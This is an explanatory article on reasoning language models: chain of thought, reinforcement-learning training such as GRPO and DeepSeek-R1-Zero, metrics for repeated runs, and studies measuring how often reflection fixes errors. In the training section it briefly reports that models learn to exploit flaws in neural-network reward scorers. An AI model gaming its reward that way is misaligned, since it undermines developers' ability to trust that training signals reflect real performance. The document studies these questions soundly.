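# Reasoning and Reflection in Generative AI Models, and Why Their Behaviour Is Hard to Predict

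## What reasoning and reflection mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The leading ones today are *reasoning models*, which their developers have trained to write a long sequence of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. The chain of thought often contains passages that appear to recheck an earlier step or question an answer the model was about to give. These passages are called *reflection*, whether or not they change anything.

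Reasoning models can solve some very hard problems, but it is still difficult to predict which problems a given model will solve, what its successor will be able to do, or whether the same question will get the same answer twice. Knowing how a model produces text makes much of this easier to understand.

### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of the input "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model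 then assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the". The model generates all its text by repeating this process, including its chain of thought.

A setting called *temperature* controls how widely the odds spread. The network first gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

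Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, shows the effect on three candidate words:

| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of possible next tokens, only how often the unlikely ones are chosen. Even at a temperature of zero, the output is not fully deterministic, according to the tutorial site Real Python. Customers mostly can't use that setting on the newest reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the same advice for the company's current models.

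### Why writing the steps down helps

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design that passes the text through a fixed stack of layers for each token it produces, however hard the question is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that within one pass, information can move forward at most as many steps as there are layers. A longer question makes the computation wider but not deeper. To get more depth, the model has to produce a token and feed it back in. A model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes in sequence, and the tokens carry results from one pass to the next.

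If someone swaps five cups in a row a hundred times, the final order depends on every swap and the sequence they came in. A person who writes down the order after each swap needs only the last line and the next swap to work out each new order. A chain of thought does the same job for a language model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. With $T$ written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates can. One of the paper's examples is tracking repeated rearrangements of five objects, which, if some standard conjectures hold, a transformer can't do in a single pass once the input is long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023)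 adds a simpler-sounding example, checking whether two points in a graph are connected.

Proofs of this kind show what some transformer could compute, which may not be what any trained transformer does. He and his colleagues therefore tested trained models on a version of the cups problem in which a random guess is right one time in sixty. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running order of the cups solved the problem for inputs of every length tested. When the researchers erased this written chain and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance.

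They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how many of those problems a model could in principle solve in a single pass, so the drop only shows how heavily these models depend on their chains, and another model might depend on its chain less.

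The written text also serves as working memory. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can reread everything in front of it, so it can often look up a result instead of keeping track of it internally. But this memory takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can process, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a written step may be wrong, or later computation may ignore it.

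### From a prompt to a setting

Researchers first got models to write out their steps by changing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question and did no retraining. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model gave 27. With worked examples to imitate, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and correctly concluded that 3 + 6 = 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on a collection of school word problems, but it had little effect on one-step problems or lowered scores.

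In one of their control experiments, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and in another it wrote the steps after the answer. The gain vanished in both, so for these models the steps had to have content and come before the answer. Other researchers soon found that the instruction "let's think step by step" helped even without examples, as Li and colleagues recount.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's more successful attempts more likely. It released an early version, o1-preview, immediately and the full o1 that December. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more *test-time compute*,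 the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A model can use this extra computation to produce a longer chain of thought or to make repeated attempts at a problem. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

Others followed within months. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert lists DeepSeek's R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025, then Qwen 3 that April. R1-Zero learned to write a chain of thought through reinforcement learning alone, and Qwen 3 let users turn thinking on and off. By December 2025, DeepSeek had built reasoning into the use of tools such as search and code.

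Reasoning effort is now a setting. Neither Claude Fable 5.2, which has five effort levels, nor GPT-6 Astra lets users turn thinking off, though some smaller GPT-6 models do. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, the lowest level skips thinking on simple tasks and the highest puts no limit on its depth. Effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At the upper levels, Anthropic has seen Fable 5.2 start subordinate copies of a model to review its own work. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous version from thinking, but it doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

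### Three senses of "reflection"

Suppose a model is adding up the prime numbers below 20 in its chain of thought. It writes "58 + 19 = 67" and then "Wait, let me check that." People who say that the model is reflecting could mean any of three things.

They may mean only the wording. "Wait" is a token like any other, and it appears because the odds favoured it at that point.

After writing "let me check", a model may redo a sum and correct its answer from 67 to 77. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* if nothing outside the model pointed to the error. But the model could just as well arrive at 67 again, or replace a correct 77 with a wrong number.

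Reflection may also mean that the model has accurate knowledge of its own processing. If a model writes "I forgot to carry the one" after an addition mistake, it is making a claim about what happened inside the network. That claim would explain the mistake but might still be false, since the human text used to train the model contains many examples of people explaining addition mistakes that way.

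Reflective wording alone doesn't show that a check was useful or that the model has self-knowledge. To show that a check was useful, we have to compare the answers before and after it with the right answer. To show self-knowledge, we need evidence about the network other than the model's own account. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", which is a claim about useful checks. It supported the claim with sample transcripts and higher exam scores, but neither shows how often a correction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

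### Is "reasoning" a fair name?

There is a good case for calling a chain of thought reasoning. It breaks a problem into parts, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. Removing the steps makes the answers worse. For tasks that need many operations in sequence, He and colleagues proved that if the chain is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy falls to what a single pass can achieve, however the model was trained. If a person's notes played that part in solving a problem, few people would hesitate to call the process reasoning. OpenAI itself compares o1 to a human who thinks for a long time before answering a hard question.

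Sceptics reply that the word suggests a mind talking to itself, and that this picture may not fit a language model. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes transformers that, with suitable training, did better on certain problems when they could produce a string of meaningless dots before answering. The dots revealed nothing about the computation behind them, and ordinary sentences could likewise accompany a computation they don't describe. Li and colleagues also mention that worked examples containing incorrect steps can still improve a model's answers. And people are quick to see a mind in text. Jurafsky and Martin recall that users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, became deeply involved with it emotionally.

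The evidence on the two sides conflicts less than it first seems to. The dots helped on problems that split into pieces a network can work on side by side. A dot can't hold an intermediate result, so dots don't help with the cups problem. Wei and colleagues saw no gain from dots, probably because their models had never been trained to use them. He and colleagues also found that shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did no harm, though it would ruin a human argument. The order mattered while the model was writing the chain, but they explain that once the chain is finished, the answer is easy to read off in whatever order the sentences stand.

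Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but the term "reasoning" is still a fair description of a process in which the model uses results it has already written to produce later ones. The term misleads when readers assume that the chain of thought truthfully reports what produced the answer. Whether it does is a separate question, to be settled by experiments.

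### Three kinds of unpredictability

A model's ability varies across tasks. On one test of graduate-level science, o1 got 92.8% of the physics questions right and 64.7% of the chemistry questions. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves. It is more troublesome when a model does well at something people find hard and fails at something they find easy, because human experience is then a poor guide to what the model can do. This unevenness relative to the human pattern is called *jaggedness*.

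Ability also varies across model generations, sometimes unpredictably. An *emergent ability* is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not foreseeable by extrapolation. The ability to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting is an example. Wei and colleagues found that small models prompted this way wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, so a researcher extrapolating from the small models would have dropped the idea.

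Behaviour also varies across *runs*, where a run is one attempt by one model at one task. The model samples each token, and all later tokens depend on it, so a single different word near the start can change the rest of a solution.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Three measures describe how a model fares when it attempts the same tasks repeatedly. *pass@1* is the average share of single runs that succeed. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of $k$ runs. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in every one of $k$ runs. For a task with success probability $p$ and independent runs,

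$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

A tester doesn't know $p$. The usual procedure is to run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and ask what fraction of all possible sets of $k$ runs contains at least one success, or contains nothing but successes:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

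The tester then averages over the tasks.

The right measure depends on the use. pass@k suits work where something can pick out the good attempt, such as code that comes with automatic tests. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. A company answering customers can't make many attempts and keep only the best one. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents (models that act through tools over many steps), introduced pass^k for that reason.

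One imaginary model has a 90% chance of solving any task on each run, independent of its other runs. Another solves the same 90% of tasks on every run and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Second model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The averages are equal, but a business would have to handle the two models differently. Over 1,000 tasks with four runs each, the first model fails at least once on about 344, and nobody can predict which ones. The second fails on the same 100 every time, so a tester can identify them in advance and send them to a person.

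Real systems solve some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published research, reports that an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded on 22.2% of single runs at the hardest level and solved 8.9% of tasks on all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 1% if every task had the same 22.2% chance of success, and 22.2% if the agent had always solved the same tasks.

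Both formulas for $p$ assume independent runs, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) cautions that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or stored data from earlier requests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a task with no successes in a few runs may still have a real chance of success.

The more common problem is that testers don't repeat runs at all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only pass@1, often from a single run. Such a study would find about 100 failures in 1,000 tasks for either imaginary model. Rerunning the failed tasks once would distinguish them, because the first model would solve about 90 of its 100 and the second would solve none.

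## Training studies: where reflection comes from

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. During *pre-training*, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting *base model* continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. Later training makes it usable. A phrase like "wait, let me check" could come from the pre-training text, from worked examples that the developers added afterwards, or from reinforcement learning. Outside researchers could investigate this in 2025 because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its training method and released its models.

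### How the training works

DeepSeek used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program automatically checks the result of each attempt. The company's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is still the predominant choice, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step had four parts:

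1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scored every answer. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
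4. It adjusted the network to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison produces a number called the *advantage*. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

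| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. The model learns nothing from a question it fails every time, because no answer in the group is better than the others.

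The adjustment itself increases the average, over all the answers, of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability before. If the advantage is positive, it pays to raise $\rho_i$, but only up to $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, it pays to lower $\rho_i$, but only down to $1-\varepsilon$. These limits keep one batch of answers from changing the model too much. DeepSeek also added a penalty for drifting far from a recent copy of the model.

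Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful correction or a pointless one, because the reflection itself is not scored. In the example with two right answers out of eight, if "let me check" appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantages for that phrase add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. If it appears in both right answers and the same three wrong ones, they add up to about +1.73, and the phrase becomes more common even if none of the checks caught a mistake. Over many thousands of questions, useful habits should still tend to spread more, because they turn up more often in right answers, but habits that merely accompany right answers will spread too.

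DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unscored because its researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because they had observed that models learn to exploit such a scorer's flaws during large-scale training.

### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and went straight into reinforcement learning, with no training on worked examples in between. The prompt specified a reasoning process followed by an answer, but not what the reasoning should look like. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers to the training questions grew steadily longer.

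They also contained more reflective wording as training went on. Three people listed ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this sudden increase an "aha moment", after a passage that an intermediate version of the model wrote while solving an equation with nested square roots: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." When the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during the training.

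The score is impressive, but the evidence about reflection is weaker. The word list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and the count rises as answers get longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and it attributes a jump in both length and score at that point to the change. The burst of "wait" in the "aha moment" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may explain some of it. In the famous passage, the model goes back to the original equation and squares both sides, which it had already done. The published excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so readers can't tell whether starting again helped.

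R1 is better known than R1-Zero, but it is weaker evidence about where reflection comes from. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Some of R1's reflective phrases may have come from those examples.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Sea AI Lab checked whether the base models used in small-scale copies of the experiment already wrote reflective phrases. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, they gave several families of base models 500 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each of ten temperatures. They looked for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but ignored "wait" because they thought it too ambiguous. Every family except Llama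 produced such phrases without any reinforcement learning.

Many of these reflections did not help. In one Qwen model's answers, some reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, but others replaced a right answer with a wrong one or repeated themselves without reaching any answer. The researchers called the last two kinds *superficial self-reflection*. In a smaller Qwen model, most of the reflective phrases were in wrong answers. A model might write such phrases mostly on questions that are too hard for it, so this doesn't show that reflecting caused the errors.

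Liu and colleagues had another explanation for why the answers grew longer. They trained a small model on a number puzzle and gave it 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a right answer. For the first 88 steps the model mostly learned to get the 0.1, which meant finishing within the length limit, and its answers got shorter. After that it scored higher by trying more combinations of numbers, and its answers got longer. In a second experiment, on ordinary mathematics problems, the number of reflective phrases didn't follow the length of the answers. They still thought training was valuable because it turned superficial reflection into effective reflection.

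None of this involved DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero had started from. In March 2025 the group ran it on 500 mathematics questions for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It too wrote "Aha!" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula. The stage direction reads like an internet forum post, and the model had probably picked up the "wait" from human writing too. DeepSeek's observation that "wait" was almost absent early in training can still be true if the base model writes it only occasionally.

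The same paper found a flaw in the algorithm that could lengthen answers without improving them. Standard GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. When the researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned as well as before. Longer chains of thought are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

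Llama, the exception among the base models, raises the question of whether developers can add reflection to a model that lacks it. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues trained models, including a Llama chat model, on demonstrations of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for taking more steps. The models began to backtrack and verify their work. Because they trained on demonstrations first, though, the reward may only have strengthened habits they had already copied.

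### Watching reflection develop during pre-training

Counting phrases can't show whether a base model can use a reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested this more directly. The researchers took correct chains of thought, planted small errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, a family of open models, that its developers had saved throughout pre-training. The six problem sets covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. One early snapshot continued a faulty chain with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

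In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. That standard is very easy to meet, since some sets contained thousands of problems. Accuracy also rose fairly consistently with the amount of pre-training, which is more informative.

Models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. The researchers tested this only on questions that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong. In 154 of the 240 combinations, the model corrected at least one of its mistakes. With more pre-training, models wrote much more often that they had made an error, but on most of the problem sets their accuracy improved far less.

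The researchers also varied the prompt after the faulty chain, using no prompt, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake". After "Wait," alone, a model sometimes pointed out an error. When it did, it was about as accurate as a model given the longer prompt, and otherwise it did about as well as a model given no prompt. So the word helped by making the model more likely to look for an error, and that likelihood grew with pre-training.

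*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Qwen base model with a version trained on R1's chains of thought. On a set of mathematics problems, the base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers and the retrained version in nearly all of them. When the researchers gave the base model the opening of the retrained model's chain, cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Much of the difference between the two models therefore remained even when they were given the same text.

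At each layer a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. Zhu and colleagues averaged the hidden states at tokens that came just before "wait", averaged those at similar tokens with no "wait" soon afterwards, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave them a direction $v$ associated with reflection. They could then turn reflection up or down by changing the hidden state $h$ as the model wrote:

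$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the state already points along $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Turning reflection up in a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 44.8% to 56.8%. In a model of the same size that had learned from R1, it raised accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.5%. Turning reflection down in that model shortened its answers by about a third and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

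The direction seems to do something more useful than lengthen answers. It doubled the length of the base model's answers, but when the researchers instead made the model continue by inserting "wait", its answers were even longer and its accuracy reached only 46.0%. The direction may represent a general tendency to work carefully rather than reflection in particular, and it made the same base model slightly worse on graduate-level science questions.

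Together, these experiments make it very unlikely that reflection originated in reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues allow for this in their conclusion, where they credit pre-trained models with "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. But R1-Zero's training clearly made reflection much more common.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A similar question about reasoning ability as a whole is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or only makes it solve more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. Measuring pass@1 can't settle this, because it rises either way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, with $k$ as high as 1,024.

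The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

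As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of runs and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of runs and never solves B.

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The training algorithm makes this outcome plausible. In 16 attempts at problem B, the base model has a 28% chance of producing at least one right answer, so B usually contributes nothing to the training. Problem A contributes almost every time, and the changes that help with A may disturb whatever occasionally worked on B. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the related point that training for the highest average reward can leave a model producing nearly the same output every time.

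A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. On 25 very hard questions from a set of school word problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain for 24, and the trained model had done so for 23 of its own 25. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code has to pass every test. The researchers also argued that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of its trained version. Their evidence for this is thinner because it comes from only two problems. They measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers to these problems, and found them among the answers it tends to produce.

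By contrast, a Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every value of $k$. Training on a stronger model's output can evidently give a weaker model methods that it would rarely or never have produced on its own.

How developers train a model may matter as much as which method they use. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute and argues that a curriculum (a planned progression of training problems) can take a model beyond its base. This would address a weakness of GRPO, which is that a model trained with it learns nothing from problems it always fails. If easier problems first raise the model's success rate on a hard problem from zero to a few per cent, it can start to learn from the hard one. Yue and colleagues left room for such a result, since their finding concerned the methods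 in use at the time and they said they didn't know whether much more training would change it.

The two sides also disagree about what should count as an ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. One could say that the training added nothing, since the base model could have found the proof, but in practice only the trained model is useful to someone who needs it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a laboratory to run. That is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but it becomes less convincing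 as solutions get longer.

Most of the models Yue and colleagues studied had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. In 2026, much stronger AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They can't have copied the solutions from their pre-training text, because no one had written them yet. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, since a base model might have found the same solutions in an enormous number of attempts. But their result doesn't set a limit on what reasoning models can do. The safest conclusion is that short reinforcement learning runs on small models mostly made existing abilities more reliable, while somewhat narrowing the range of problems they could solve. It is still unknown whether longer training on the largest models adds abilities.

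### More reflection and better answers

R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model and scores far higher, but the reflection may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues examined R1-Zero's answers to their 500 questions and found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This finding is hard to interpret, because a model that reflects mainly on hard questions could get its reflective answers wrong more often than its other answers even if every check helped.

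The experiments with planted errors and altered hidden states are more informative, because the researchers changed the amount of reflection themselves and measured the effect on the score. But the scores are averages, so a gain of 12 percentage points could mean that reflection corrected 12 answers in every hundred and did no harm, or that it corrected 20 and made 8 correct answers wrong.

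## Studies of reasoning transcripts: how often reflection corrects an error

Researchers count the answers that reflection corrects or spoils by going through transcripts, the full texts a model writes during its runs. They mark every *candidate answer*, meaning each place where the model states a result for the whole problem, and compare it with the correct answer. From one candidate to the next, the answer can stay right, change from wrong to right, change from right to wrong, or stay wrong.

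A change from right to wrong can look as sensible as a correction. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 6 to a counting question about a picture of bricks. The model then incorrectly wrote that two bricks were missing on the right side, and changed its answer to 5.

Here is an invented example of a model that reflects after its first answer on every one of 1,000 problems:

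| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (700) | 680 | 20 |
| First answer wrong (300) | 30 | 270 |

This model reflects all the time, and anyone looking for impressive corrections could find 30 of them. But its accuracy only goes from 70% to 71%. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

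$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,d$$

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the harder it is for reflection to improve accuracy. If 90% of the first answers are right, reflection has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones just to keep accuracy the same.

### The first answer usually stands

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough count of this kind. It covers 3,427 transcripts from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral Small and Qwen3-8B. Another language model marked the candidate answers, and people who checked 426 of its markings agreed with 94% of them.

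More than 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many reflections followed an answer that was already right. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there were fewer mistakes to catch, than on harder ones.

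Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer reduced its token use by 29.9%, but it also lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on reflective text improves a model if the reflections change so little. They took transcripts in which the right answer appears at least six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first appearance, the second, and so on. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. The models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suspect that reflective transcripts help because they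 contain several ways to solve the same problem.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training transcripts that contained a real correction from none to all. The trained models became no better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve self-correction. The researchers compared two models before and after it and found that first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.3 points or less.

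The method misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model notices and fixes a mistake partway through a calculation, the method records only a correct first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking during the reasoning that precedes them.

### Changes of approach

A model can also abandon its method before it has stated any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these *reasoning shifts* in more than a million transcripts. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and tested them repeatedly during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether each transcript contained a shift.

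They reserved the term "aha" moment for a stricter pattern. A model has one on a given problem, at a given point in training, if:

1. it nearly always failed the problem at every earlier test;
2. it rarely changed approach on the problem in those tests;
3. its attempts that contain a shift are now right more often than its attempts overall.

For the smallest Qwen model, between 0.45% and 2.80% of the combinations of problem and test date qualified, depending on how strictly d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set the thresholds. With only eight attempts per combination, some could have qualified by chance.

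Ordinary shifts were rare too, at 6.31% of all transcripts, and in mathematics they went with lower accuracy:

| Model and task | Transcripts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
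| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often it shifted, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

The paper's headline comparison for the smallest model, 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without, is misleading because more than four-fifths of that model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The mathematics results are better evidence, but models may simply change approach when they are stuck. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the smallest model's gap from 18 points to 8, and even the remaining gap may come from attempts that had gone wrong before the shift.

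In the smallest model's mathematics transcripts, shifts were not associated with higher accuracy even when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of transcripts, those with a shift were 7 percentage points less accurate than those without one, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the other four-fifths, the gap was 23 points.

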